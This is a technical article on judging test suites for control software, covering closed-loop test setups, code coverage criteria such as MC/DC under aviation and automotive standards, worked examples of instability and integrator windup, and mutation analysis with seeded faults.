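# Test adequacy for control software with continuous dynamics

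## Controllers, closed loops and what makes a test suite adequate

Control software measures a physical process and acts on it many times a second, for example to hold a car at its cruising speed or keep a drone level. Engineers call the physical process the plant, and the software that reads the sensors and computes commands to the actuators the controller. Test adequacy is the question of when a set of tests, or test suite, is sufficient. For ordinary programs, testers usually answer it with the percentage of the code that their tests execute. A controller's behaviour also depends on the speed, position and history of the plant, so a suite can execute every line and still leave most of that behaviour untested.

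### The control cycle

*Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2023) introduces the subject with a servo motor, whose shaft the controller must turn to a desired angle. Every 0.05 seconds the controller reads an encoder, a sensor that measures the shaft's angle. It subtracts the reading from the reference value, the angle the user has asked for, and computes a voltage from the difference, called the error. It applies that voltage to the motor until the next reading. Suppose the shaft is at 50 degrees, the reference is 70 and the controller applies 0.2 volts per degree of error. The first voltage is 4 volts. If the shaft has reached 53 degrees by the next reading, the second is 3.4 volts. The cycle repeats until the error is close to zero.

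The interval between readings is the sampling period. Because the controller's output moves the plant and the plant's output determines the controller's next command, the two form a closed loop. A tester working with the closed loop chooses a reference and perhaps a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The loop then produces the sensor readings, so the tester cannot choose them directly.

Most controllers do more than multiply the error by a constant. The most common design, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, also uses the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Mandrioli and colleagues cite an industrial survey in which PID controllers make up 97% of controllers worldwide. The values a PID controller stores are part of the system's state, which is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. For the servo, these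 numbers are the shaft's angle and speed and the accumulated error. For the Crazyflie, a small open-source drone, the physical part of the state alone takes 13 numbers: three each for position, velocity and rate of rotation, and four for orientation. The same command can have quite different results from different states. For example, a servo may respond differently to a new reference when its shaft is at rest than when the shaft is spinning the wrong way.

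Controllers also switch between modes. A thermostat is a simple example. With the radiator on, the room temperature T might follow dT/dt = 25 − T and drift towards 25 degrees; with it off, T follows dT/dt = 15 − T and drifts towards 15. The thermostat switches between the two equations when T crosses a threshold. A system with differential equations inside each mode and jumps between modes when conditions are met is called a hybrid system. In *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel also apply the term to control algorithms that feature logic, timers or a mixture of digital and analog components, which includes most controllers that run on a computer. Switching matters to a tester because two runs that start almost alike can fall on different sides of a threshold and end far apart.

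### What one test consists of

A test of an ordinary function can be a single input value and its expected output. A test of a controller needs a starting state, one or more input signals (a signal is a quantity as a function of time), a duration, and an oracle, which determines whether the output is acceptable. For the servo, a test might start with the shaft at rest at 50 degrees, raise the reference to 70 degrees at once, and run for 15 seconds. The oracle accepts the run if the angle stays between 68 and 72 degrees from the tenth second onwards.

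Control engineers call this a step response. It is their standard test because one run checks several requirements: that the system settles, that it settles near the reference, and that it does so in time. All four ingredients matter, since a five-second run could not check a ten-second requirement, and starting from a spinning shaft would be a different test even with the same input. The input signals vary with the product. In *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024), a paper on cyber-physical systems (CPS), the drone tests consist of desired positions in three coordinates. The paper also tests an engine whose software adjusts the fuel injection to reach a desired speed.

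Automatic tools leave out the oracle, or expected result, more often than any other part of a test. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) distinguishes a test vector, which is only an input, from a test case, which also includes the expected result, and argues that only the requirements can supply that result. A tool can generate thousands of input signals, but until someone specifies how the controlled system should respond to each one, testers can learn little from a run beyond whether the software crashes.

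### Testing the code alone and testing the loop

The easiest way to test a controller is to call its code with a prepared list of sensor readings and compare its commands with the expected ones. This catches a wrong formula but cannot reveal an oscillation, because the prepared readings do not change in response to the commands. To detect oscillations, engineers must close the loop, which they usually do in one of four ways. In model-in-the-loop testing, both controller and plant are mathematical models. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real code against a simulated plant, on a simulated processor or an ordinary computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the code on the final product's processor but still simulates the plant. Field testing, or what Mandrioli and colleagues call real physics in the loop, involves no simulation.

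Mandrioli and colleagues used the Crazyflie to test whether each more realistic setup catches every fault the previous one caught, and more. They injected ten faults into its software, one at a time, and flew the same step response in three setups, leaving out the all-model setup because it contains no real code. Six of the ten faults fit this pattern.

| Fault | Software in the loop | Hardware in the loop | Real flight |
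|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes of the accelerometer reading swapped | Crash | No effect | Crash |
| Two gyroscope axes swapped | Crash | No effect | Crash |
| Operating system's clock at 800 Hz, not 1,000 Hz | No effect | No effect | Flight impaired |
| State estimation timed by a software pause instead of the sensor's signal | Flight impaired | No effect | No effect |
| Wrong value in a motor variable that the real drone never reads | Flight impaired | Flight impaired | No effect |
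| State estimator overwrites values it still needs | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The hardware setup missed the swapped bytes and axes because it fed in simulated readings above the faulty code. Both simulated setups missed the slow clock because the simulated physics ran on the same clock and slowed down with it. Some of the failures in simulation were false alarms caused by an emulator that represented time badly, so the evidence against a hierarchy partly reflects the faults of one simulator. That evidence also comes from a single drone and a single test per fault. Still, the slow clock and the swapped axes show that a suite's ability to find faults depends on the setup in which it runs, so an adequacy figure for a controller means little unless the reader knows which setup was used.

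The last row of the table matters most for adequacy. The faulty estimator code ran in every setup and did not compute the specified equations, yet the flights looked the same as those of the correct software. Feedback corrects for a programmer's error as it does for a gust of wind. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that the design's theoretical guarantees no longer hold for such software, so the fault might show in other conditions. They describe developing coverage measures and tests that reveal faults masked by the closed loop as an open challenge.

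### Adequacy criteria

An adequacy criterion is a rule that either states what a test suite must exercise to be sufficient or scores how far the suite has done so. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the field, defines both forms as functions of a program, a specification and a test suite. The first, a stopping rule, returns true or false, and the second, a measurement, returns a number from 0 to 1. A project can easily turn a measurement into a stopping rule by setting a threshold, such as 0.9.

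Most scores are simple fractions. The criterion sets a list of test requirements, meaning items that the suite must exercise, and the score is the number met divided by the number set. In the notation of Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*,

K(C, T) = |R(T, C)| / |C|

where C is the set of test requirements, T is the suite, and R(T, C) contains every requirement that at least one test in T meets. A requirement that ten tests meet counts once. In their worked example, they turn a rule about how a small system must respond to its inputs into a graph of 5 locations and 14 transitions. Two short tests visit 3 of the locations and 5 of the transitions, so the same suite scores 60% by one criterion and 36% by the other.

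What adequacy means therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of C. For code, C may be the set of all statements, the set of all branches, or a collection of seeded faults, like those in the drone, that the suite has to reveal. For a controller, it may also be a set of regions of the state space, clauses of the requirements or frequency bands. Zhu and colleagues point out that the score does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. A suite can be perfectly adequate even if the controller repeatedly fails its tests, since tests are meant to expose failures.

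### From proof to approximation

Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) responded in *Toward a theory of test data selection* with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program contains no errors. In their view, a test suite is adequate if passing it implies that the program is correct. To guarantee this, a criterion for selecting suites must be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the program passes either all the suites that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one suite that satisfies it reveals that error.

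To prove the theorem, suppose that a criterion is reliable and valid, and that the program passes on one suite that satisfies it. If the program contained an error, validity would guarantee that it fails on another suite that satisfies the criterion. But reliability means that the program either passes on all such suites or fails on all of them, so it contains no error.

Such a criterion is hard to find. Suppose that a servo controller's only fault is a numerical overflow that spoils every step of more than 90 degrees and nothing else. The criterion "at least one step, of any size" is valid, because some suites that satisfy it include a large step, but it is unreliable, because others do not. The criterion "steps of 10 degrees only" is reliable but invalid, because every suite that satisfies it passes. "At least one step of more than 90 degrees" is both reliable and valid, but the tester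 would have to know about the fault already to choose it for that reason. Zhu and colleagues report two general results. No computable criterion meets both conditions for all programs (William Howden, 1976), but for any given program every criterion meets at least one of them (Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand, 1980), so meeting only one does not show that a criterion is good. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that exercising all statements, or even all paths through a program, does not usually make a test reliable.

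Exhaustive testing would meet both conditions, but it is infeasible for a controller. A ten-second reference signal with a sampling period of 0.05 seconds has 200 values. If each value could take only ten levels, there would be 10^200 possible signals, even before counting different starting states. Practical criteria therefore only approximate thoroughness, and a suite that satisfies one supports some confidence in the software but does not prove it correct.

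### Four properties of a usable criterion

If no criterion can guarantee correctness, we need other grounds for preferring one to another. We can compare criteria on four properties, most of which come from the theory of ordinary software testing.

A finite test suite should be able to satisfy an adequacy criterion. Weyuker made this an axiom in 1986, and Zhu and Hall later relaxed it to require only that some finite suite can reach any given score below 1. Path coverage fails this requirement when loops make the number of paths unlimited, as in a controller that repeats one loop until somebody switches it off. A criterion that required covering every state of a continuous plant would also fail, so usable criteria divide the states into a finite number of regions. Some of the items a criterion requires may also be impossible to cover. In one of Weyuker's experiments with a criterion based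 on the paths between a variable's definition and its uses, 49% and 56% of the paths in two groups of programs were infeasible. Physics also rules out some states, such as a drone climbing at full speed while it stands on the ground.

**Adding a test should never lower the score.** Some respected criteria have violated this requirement. The original rule for seeded faults also required the program to produce correct output on the whole suite, so adding a test that found a real fault made an adequate suite inadequate. Weyuker proposed dropping that condition. Any score that averages over the tests runs the same risk, since a below-average test lowers it however much the test reveals.

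A tester's tools must be able to compute the adequacy score from recorded runs in a reasonable time, and closed-loop runs are slow. Running 100 ten-second tests against each of 250 seeded faults takes 250,000 seconds, or nearly three days, if the hardware must run in real time.

**A higher score goes with more faults found.** This property matters most and is the hardest to establish. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, observe that nobody can know how many faults remain unfound in a program, so an adequacy score is always a proxy for how well a suite finds faults. They built suites test by test for 231 real faults in Java programs and found that suites with higher scores were more likely to detect the fault. But those suites were also larger, and a larger suite finds more faults whatever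 its score. Earlier researchers had therefore compared suites of equal size, and some found that most of the correlation vanished. Chen and colleagues show that this weaker correlation can be a statistical artefact. For one fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests revealed it, so a random tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time, and with so few misses the correlation could not have exceeded 0.56. When they compared equal numbers of tests, those chosen to increase code coverage beat those chosen at random. This is decent evidence that a score can help predict fault detection, but it comes from programs without a plant and does not automatically apply to controllers.

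The link may be weak because code coverage secures only the first of four conditions for a test to reveal a fault. *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) lists these conditions: the faulty code must execute, it must produce a wrong internal state, the error must reach an output, and the oracle must judge that output to be wrong. Even a suite with no oracle can reach 100% coverage. A closed loop adds another obstacle between the wrong state and the visible output, as the drone's faulty estimator showed.

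### Measuring a suite and generating one

Testers can use an adequacy criterion in two ways. They can write tests from the requirements and then use the score to see what they missed, or they can have a tool generate whatever inputs raise the score. These uses can differ greatly in practice, although the mathematical difference is slight, since any rule for accepting suites also defines which suites a generator may produce.

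Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, compared using coverage to generate tests with using it to select from random tests. They studied seven systems: four from avionics, a model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump. Their tool generated suites to satisfy four code-based criteria, and they compared each suite with a random one of equal size. On the four avionics systems, for three of the criteria, the generated suites did significantly worse and found up to 40.6% fewer seeded faults when the oracle checked only the outputs. On the other three systems, the generated suites matched or beat the random ones but generally still found fewer than half of the faults. Suites made by selecting random tests for coverage sometimes found more faults than purely random suites of the same size, by up to 13.1%.

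A likely explanation is that a tool stops at the first input that reaches an item, even if that input is artificial or its effects never reach an output. The score then doesn't reflect the care people usually take when they write tests for other reasons. The results for the study's fourth criterion support this explanation. That criterion also requires the effect of a condition to reach a point where the oracle can observe it, and it generally did no worse than random testing.

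According to *Assisted Coverage Closure*, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, allows only tests derived from requirements and forbids reaching full code coverage by blind automatic generation. A gap in coverage is therefore a reason to ask why no requirement led to a test of that code. A tool may still propose an input that reaches the untested code, as long as an engineer consults the requirements to determine what the controller should do in that case.

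## Reading a code coverage figure for a controller

Coverage tools usually report several percentages for the same tests, because there are several ways to divide a program into parts. The safety standards for aircraft and cars apply these measures to control software too, so an engineer judging a controller's tests will often see a coverage figure before any other evidence.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

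Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that run at least once. It is a weak criterion. For example, a single test with an excessive command executes all of the instruction "if the command exceeds the limit, reduce it to the limit", but doesn't show what the code does with an ordinary command. Decision coverage requires testing both cases, because every decision, such as the expression after an "if", must evaluate to true at least once and to false at least once. Branch coverage, the term in the automotive standard, is nearly the same thing.

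A decision can combine several conditions, which are the single flags or comparisons that "and", "or" and "not" join together. Take a cruise control that must switch itself off when this decision is true:

(brake or clutch) and engaged

Two tests give full decision coverage: one with the brake pressed while the cruise control is engaged, and one with neither pedal pressed. Both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the clutch. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) rules this out because the tests must show each condition changing the outcome on its own, and four tests are enough to do that here.

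| Test | Brake | Clutch | Engaged | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the brake, and the outcome changes, so the brake independently affects it. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the clutch, and tests 1 and 4 for the engaged flag.

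A decision with n independent conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2^n. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports more than 20,000 Boolean expressions from five airborne units. Two of the expressions had 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests per second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years. But about four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing more than decision coverage.

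The table follows the strict form of the rule, in which everything except the condition under test stays fixed. That is impossible when a condition appears twice, as A does in "(A and B) or (A and C)". Hayhurst and colleagues therefore use a looser form, masking MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as the logic shows they did not cause the new outcome.

A controller's logic consists largely of comparisons with numbers, and even full MC/DC coverage is weak evidence that those numbers are correct. If the requirement is to act when x ≤ 5000, the test values −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed 500 instead. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing each comparison with values just below, on and just above the threshold, though none of the coverage criteria requires this.

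### What the standards ask for

DO-178C grades airborne software from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, orders its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) the opposite way, with ASIL D the most demanding. The aviation column below follows the objectives that Hayhurst and colleagues list for DO-178B; DO-178C kept them. The automotive column draws on *Assisted Coverage Closure* for statement coverage, the software company Qt for branch coverage, and *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) for MC/DC.

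| Criterion | DO-178C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Levels A, B and C | Highly recommended for ASIL A and B, recommended for C and D |
| Decision or branch coverage | Levels A and B | Recommended for ASIL A, highly recommended for B, C and D |
| MC/DC | Level A | Highly recommended for ASIL D |

DO-178C accepts only tests derived from requirements, so the order of work matters as much as the coverage percentage. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain and colleagues describe how engineers first check that their tests cover the requirements, and only then measure which parts of the code the same tests exercised. The second step is needed because such tests cannot show that the software does nothing beyond its requirements. Code that no requirement called for may never run during testing but could still do something dangerous in flight.

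According to Sun and colleagues, a gap in the coverage report indicates that a requirement is missing or that nobody specified what the code should do there. An engineer who writes a test from the untested code loses this information and will be tempted to treat the code's output as correct. Such a test also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official clarifications under which code counts as exercised only if somebody has also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. A coverage tool usually cannot check that, so its raw percentage may be too high.

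A clause in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, reproduced in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), requires teams to measure structural coverage to evaluate how complete their tests are. If they judge the coverage insufficient, they must either add tests or give a rationale. The clause itself sets no percentage, so 94% may be acceptable if the team gives a good explanation of why the remaining 6% is not covered.

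### One line of code at two sampling periods

A very small controller is enough to show what these figures leave out. Let the plant obey

dx/dt = −x + u

where x might be the temperature of a small oven above that of the room, and u the heating. The entire control code is one line:

u = 21(r − x)

Here r is the reference. The computer executes the line once per sampling period of h seconds and holds u constant until the next reading. With u constant, the plant's equation has an exact solution over one period:

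x_next = e^(−h) x + (1 − e^(−h)) u

Substituting the control line for u gives

x_next = (22e^(−h) − 21) x + 21(1 − e^(−h)) r

The loop is at rest when x_next equals x, at x = 21r/22, about 95% of the reference. A controller that only multiplies the error usually leaves a small gap like this between x and the reference. Subtracting 21r/22 from both sides shows that each step multiplies the deviation from this steady value by 22e^(−h) − 21.

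At a sampling period of 0.01 seconds, this factor is 0.78, so the deviation shrinks by about a fifth at every step and 8% of it remains after a tenth of a second. At a period of 0.1 seconds, the factor is −1.09, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 9% at every step. Starting from x = 0 with r = 1, the first five readings are 0, 2.00, −0.19, 2.20 and −0.41. If the heater had no limits, x would be about 84 units from where it should be after five seconds.

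One test executes the line, so statement coverage is 100% at both sampling periods. The code contains no decisions, so decision coverage and MC/DC add nothing. Checking the line's output does not help either, because with r = 1 and x = 0.5 the code computes the correct command, 10.5, at both periods.

The loop can fail without any edit to the line, and inspecting the line alone would not reveal the fault. The design also looks sound on paper, because if the controller acted continuously, the closed loop would obey dx/dt = −22x + 21r and every deviation would die out. The loop becomes unstable when the controller holds each command too long, and the limit is h = ln 1.1, or about 0.095 seconds. An engineer who lengthened the period from 0.09 to 0.1 seconds to save processor time, perhaps in a configuration file, would make a stable loop unstable without changing any coverage figure.

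Real projects are exposed to this kind of fault. For *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), Chur, Johnsen and colleagues examined 184 controllers in open-source robot software. Many of the developers had turned continuous designs into code ad hoc and left the timing of the loop to the middleware, the layer that connects a robot's programs. Chur and colleagues call the testing superficial and found no systematic check that the guarantees from control theory still held in the code. Their findings may not apply to certified aircraft, and they did not count how many of the loops misbehave. But a coverage target would not have alerted these developers to a badly chosen sampling period.

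### A branch held for one second or sixty

The next version of the controller has branches to cover. It keeps the gain of 21 and the safe period of 0.01 seconds and adds two common features. An integrator, z, accumulates the error to remove the 5% remainder. A limit keeps the command between −2 and 2, the range the actuator can deliver. An actuator at its limit is in saturation.

```
e = r - x
z = z + 0.01*e
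v = 21*e + z
if v > 2:       u = 2
else if v < -2: u = -2
else:           u = v
```

Suppose x and z start at zero and the user sets the reference r to 3. The plant cannot reach 3, since full power only takes x to 2. The user then lowers r to 1.

In a short test, the reference stays at 3 for one second. By then x has reached 1.26 and z about 2.3. When the reference drops, v becomes about −3.3, so the code briefly takes the lower-limit branch and then the unlimited one. Within a tenth of a second, x is within 10% of the new reference, which an engineer with that tolerance would accept. This single test executes every statement and takes every branch both ways, so all three coverage figures are 100%.

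In a long test the reference stays at 3 for sixty seconds. The error never falls below 1, because x cannot exceed 2, and z climbs to about 62. When the reference drops to 1, the error becomes −1 and v is −21 + 62 = 41, so the code keeps commanding full power. The integrator falls by only 1 per second, so v takes 39 seconds to drop to 2, and x stays at twice the reference throughout. x then takes more than another minute to come within 5% of the reference.

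Control engineers call this integrator windup, and a common fix is to stop accumulating the error while the actuator is at its limit. The long test exercises three of the four branch outcomes, for 75% coverage, because it never takes the lower-limit branch. The short test reaches 100% but reveals almost nothing. A tool that selected tests by coverage would keep the short test and could discard the long one as redundant.

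### Why the percentages carry over badly

In an ordinary program, different behaviours often come from different parts of the code. For example, one branch handles a valid password and another handles an invalid one. Executing all the code therefore gives at least a rough sample of the behaviours. In a controller, the connection between code and behaviour is much weaker, for several separate reasons.

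Equations have almost no syntax to cover. The plant above is a single equation and its control law a single assignment, but together they can produce smooth settling, oscillation or runaway growth. Industrial control code often has little more syntax. In *Coverage Metrics for Continuous Function Charts*, Alyokhin, Elbel and colleagues studied a graphical language that Siemens offers for industrial automation and that is also used for railways. Engineers draw a controller as connected blocks, from which a generator produces code. For each timing event, that code is a nearly straight list of computations, with no loops or jumps and only single conditions, so full control-flow coverage is trivial to reach. Alyokhin and colleagues proposed generating a second, slower version purely for measurement, in which the diagram's logic reappears as branches and compound conditions. This allows coverage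 of that logic to be measured, but it cannot create branches for behaviour that lies in the equations.

Counting states instead of statements fails as well. Wang, Hwang and Yu point out in *Numerical Coverage Estimation for the Symbolic Simulation of Real-Time Systems* that finitely many visited states out of infinitely many always give a ratio of zero. Recording the whole path of each run still gives zero, because a curve has no area, and even a thousand paths drawn on a graph of position against speed cover none of it. Storing numbers with finite precision makes the number of states finite, but the ratio remains tiny. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10^38 possible combinations of bits, so a billion recorded states would cover roughly 3 × 10^−30 of them. Wang and colleagues therefore count regions of states. They note that large regions take fewer tests to cover but may contain both safe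 and dangerous states, so a test in the safe part marks the whole region as covered.

A coverage percentage also leaves out history and duration. The tool records that a branch ran, and perhaps how often, but the percentage is the same whether the controller stayed there for one sampling period or six thousand. In the windup example, the damage was in the value of z, which grew every time a certain line ran, but the tool had marked that line as covered after the first time. Delays cause similar problems in mode logic. Many requirements have the form "leave this mode only after so many seconds", and testing each outcome of the final decision once does not show whether the timer started at the right moment.

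Feedback determines which inputs the code receives. A working controller keeps the state x near its target, so the code for large deviations and failed sensors may rarely run. An engineer can raise the coverage figure by calling that code directly with invented readings. But the plant has never been in the condition those readings describe, so the calls do not show whether the controller can bring it back. A coverage figure of 100% therefore does not show whether the code was tested in the loop or through isolated calls.

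Finally, errors in control are often matters of degree. A wrong branch in a payroll program may pay somebody twice, which is plainly wrong. If a programmer typed 12 instead of 21 in the one-line controller, x would settle at 92.3% of the reference instead of 95.5% and would get there more slowly. Whether that is a fault depends on the tolerance in the requirements. The sampling period has the same gradual effect almost up to the point of instability:

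| Sampling period | Factor per step | Time until 2% of the deviation remains | Statement coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.78 | 0.16 s | 100% |
| 0.05 s | −0.07 | 0.1 s | 100% |
| 0.09 s | −0.89 | about 3 s | 100% |
| 0.095 s | −0.99 | about 60 s | 100% |
| 0.1 s | −1.09 | never | 100% |

Code coverage records only whether the tests exercised each code element, so the score doesn't show that a control loop took sixty seconds to settle. To see a loop approaching instability, a tester has to measure the signal itself.

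### The same logic written in two ways

One might still trust MC/DC for the part of a controller that really is logic, such as the decision when to switch modes. Even there the percentage depends on how the programmer laid out the code. The cruise-control decision could equally well occupy two lines:

```
pedal = brake or clutch
switch_off = pedal and engaged
```

The behaviour is identical, but each line is now a separate decision, and a different set of four tests satisfies MC/DC on both.

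| Test | Brake | Clutch | Engaged | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | true | true | true |

Tests 1, 2 and 3 show that each pedal changes the value of "pedal", but in tests 1 and 2 the cruise control is not engaged, so the change never reaches the output. If the programmer had written "and" instead of "or" in the first line, the cruise control would switch off only when the driver pressed the brake and the clutch together, and all four tests would still pass. The four tests for the one-line version would catch this mistake, because one of them presses the brake alone while the cruise control is engaged.

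This example is adapted from *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* by Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), who score the second set of tests at 33% on the one-line version. They add that there is no standard way to score partial MC/DC, so figures below 100% from different tools may not be comparable.

Rajan and colleagues measured this effect on six civil avionics systems, which managed cockpit displays and flight guidance modes. For each system, they generated tests that reached the highest possible MC/DC on a version with many small decisions, then ran the same tests on an equivalent version with the intermediate variables inlined into larger expressions. Coverage fell on all six, and the average drop over the study's systems was 29.5%. One suite went from 100% to 13.6%. Coverage hardly changed on two toy examples, so small demonstrations can hide the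 effect.

*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016), a larger follow-up on four avionics systems, found the same pattern. Suites built for the simple versions reached only 13% to 68% MC/DC coverage on the complex ones, where they also found fewer seeded faults. Suites built for the complex versions generally reached 100% on the simple ones, but they had between 2.25 and nearly 17 times as many tests. A developer can therefore save a lot of work by splitting expressions up, whether to make the code more readable or to make certification cheaper. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on the complex, folded version, whichever version the product contains.

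The advice matters most for teams that design controllers as block diagrams in Simulink, a widely used modelling tool. According to its 2015 documentation, as Gay and colleagues read it, Simulink measured MC/DC separately for each logic block, which corresponds to the two-line version and gives the higher figure. Compilation can change the figure again. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement of a logic-heavy program might cover 75% or less of the instructions the compiler produces. Readers of a coverage report therefore need to know whether the figure refers to the model, the source code or the compiled program.

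### What a gap can reveal

Coverage is still useful. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) states, "Low coverage indicates inadequate testing, but very high coverage guarantees little." For a controller, the informative part of the report is the list of elements that no test reached, particularly those in the logic around the equations.

Kumar and Vasi, in *Validating Design Requirements Using Model Coverage*, describe a simple case from MathWorks, the company that makes Simulink. Their cruise controller had passed its functional tests, which were derived from the requirements, but the coverage report showed that one switch had never selected its first input. A tool they used to generate further tests proved that no test could make it do so. The switch selected that input only when the speed exceeded 150 metres per second (540 km/h), but the rest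 of the design kept the speed between 0 and 100. The code implemented the requirement exactly, so no test derived from that requirement would have exposed the mistake. The team changed the threshold to 75. The article advertises the company's tools and its example is small, but in other designs too, an unreachable branch often means that two requirements contradict each other.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes. They first ran functional tests in a closed loop with a simulated spacecraft, then added tests until they had satisfied MC/DC. The functional tests alone caught several serious errors, including one path between two modes that skipped the required delay. However, they left much of the error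 handling unexecuted because no sensor failed in the simulation.

Some of the coverage gaps were specific to control. The software limited the torque of a momentum wheel in both directions, but the simulated satellite had never reached the negative limit. Another torque-limiting function had never run at all, and was no longer needed because a different part of the program already did its work. Most of the tests that Dupuy and Leveson wrote for the remaining gaps showed the software to be correct, but one exposed a pointer that the code never set, which crashed the program after a bad magnetometer reading.

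A coverage report on one satellite's control program exposed an error in how it handled the solar paddles. Unfolding the paddles changes the satellite's inertia matrix, which describes how its mass resists rotation, so the controller has to select the right matrix. An earlier version of the program stored the state of the paddles as 0 or 1. A later version used four bits, one for each paddle, but the programmers had not updated every comparison. With all four paddles out, the value was 15, the old test for 1 failed, and the controller used the matrix for folded paddles. The two matrices were so similar that nobody noticed a difference in the simulated flight, but the coverage report showed that one side of the decision had never run.

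Here feedback and small differences had hidden a fault from the functional tests. Structural coverage revealed it because the fault was in a decision with an outcome that never occurred. Dupuy and Leveson found that every test they added for MC/DC related to an important feature of the software, contrary to the complaint that such tests only toggle variables to satisfy an auditor. The work took about 40% of their total testing time. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, so MC/DC was hardly more difficult than decision coverage, but it led them to one problem that decision coverage could have missed. They caution that this is a single data point, and MC/DC may require more extra effort for software with more complicated decisions.

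## Checking a suite against seeded faults

A car's fuel gauge needs a controller to filter the tank sensor's signal and compute the volume from it, because the tank has an irregular shape and the fuel sloshes when the car brakes. In *Automated Test Suite Generation for Time-continuous Simulink Models* (2016), Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues use a simplified controller of this kind to show how tests can cover a whole model and still miss a fault. One test is enough to execute every part of the model. They then attach one line in the model to the wrong point and compare two input signals that give the same coverage. With the first, the faulty model's output almost matches the correct one, and an engineer who tolerates small deviations would accept it. With the second, the computed fuel level is far off.

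A coverage report does not show which of these two inputs a suite contains. One way to find out is to plant faults and count how many the suite reveals, which testers call mutation analysis. Each faulty copy of the program or model is a mutant, and a suite "kills" a mutant when at least one of its tests reveals the fault.

### From a seeded fault to a score

A tool first makes many copies of the model and changes one small thing in each. It may negate a signal, add an offset, replace a sum with a product, or turn a "less than" into a "less than or equal to". The engineer then runs the suite on the original and on every copy, decides how large a difference counts as detection, and computes

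mutation score = faults revealed / (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

A valid mutant is one that compiles. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can detect it.

The detection rule needs more thought for a controller than for most programs, because almost any change to a controller alters its signals a little. Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues, in *Effective Test Suites for Mixed Discrete-Continuous Stateflow Controllers* (2015), measure the distance between a faulty output s and the correct output s′ as

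d(s, s′) = √(Σ (s_i − s′_i)²) / (√(k + 1) × (max − min))

where the sum runs over the k + 1 samples of the run, and max and min are the limits of the signal's range. This is the root-mean-square difference as a fraction of the range. They count a fault as revealed if d exceeds 0.2 in at least one test, a value they settled on with engineers as the point where a person looking at the plots would be sure of a failure.

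The oven controller from the previous section, which has an integrator and a heating limit, is small enough to seed with faults by hand. Suppose the suite is a single one-minute test in which the reference steps from 0 to 1. The heating limit keeps x between −2 and 2, so its range is 4.

| Seeded change | Effect on x | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| `e = r + x` instead of `e = r - x` | Climbs to 2 and stays there | 0.25 |
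| `z = z - 0.01*e` instead of `z + 0.01*e` | Climbs to 0.94, then sinks to 0.12 | 0.09 |
| `12*e` instead of `21*e` | Approaches 1 slightly more slowly | 0.002 |
| `v >= 2` instead of `v > 2` | None | 0 |

The two versions in the last row could differ only when v is exactly 2, and then both set u to 2. That mutant is therefore equivalent to the original and does not count toward the score. With a threshold of 0.2, the test reveals one of the remaining three faults and scores 33%.

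The reversed integrator shows a weakness of this distance. The plot clearly shows that x had sunk to an eighth of its target, but the formula averages over the whole minute, which dilutes a failure that comes late. If the test runs for two minutes, x falls to −2, the distance rises to 0.45 and the score doubles to 67%. A mutation score therefore means little without the detection rule and the length of the runs.

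### What the score adds in an industrial project

In *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026) tried the method at DUCO, which makes ventilation systems for buildings. DUCO's engineers already measured the coverage of their unit tests but kept finding defects late in development. Kavak and colleagues seeded 459 faults in three production models and ran the existing suites. They counted a fault as revealed when it triggered an assertion that the engineers had built into the test models.

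| Model | Tests | Decision coverage | Seeded faults | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing stage with limits | 5 | 100% | 89 | 82.0% |
| Scaling PID controller | 21 | 69.6% | 324 | 41.0% |
| Heating controller | 1 | 100% | 46 | 95.7% |

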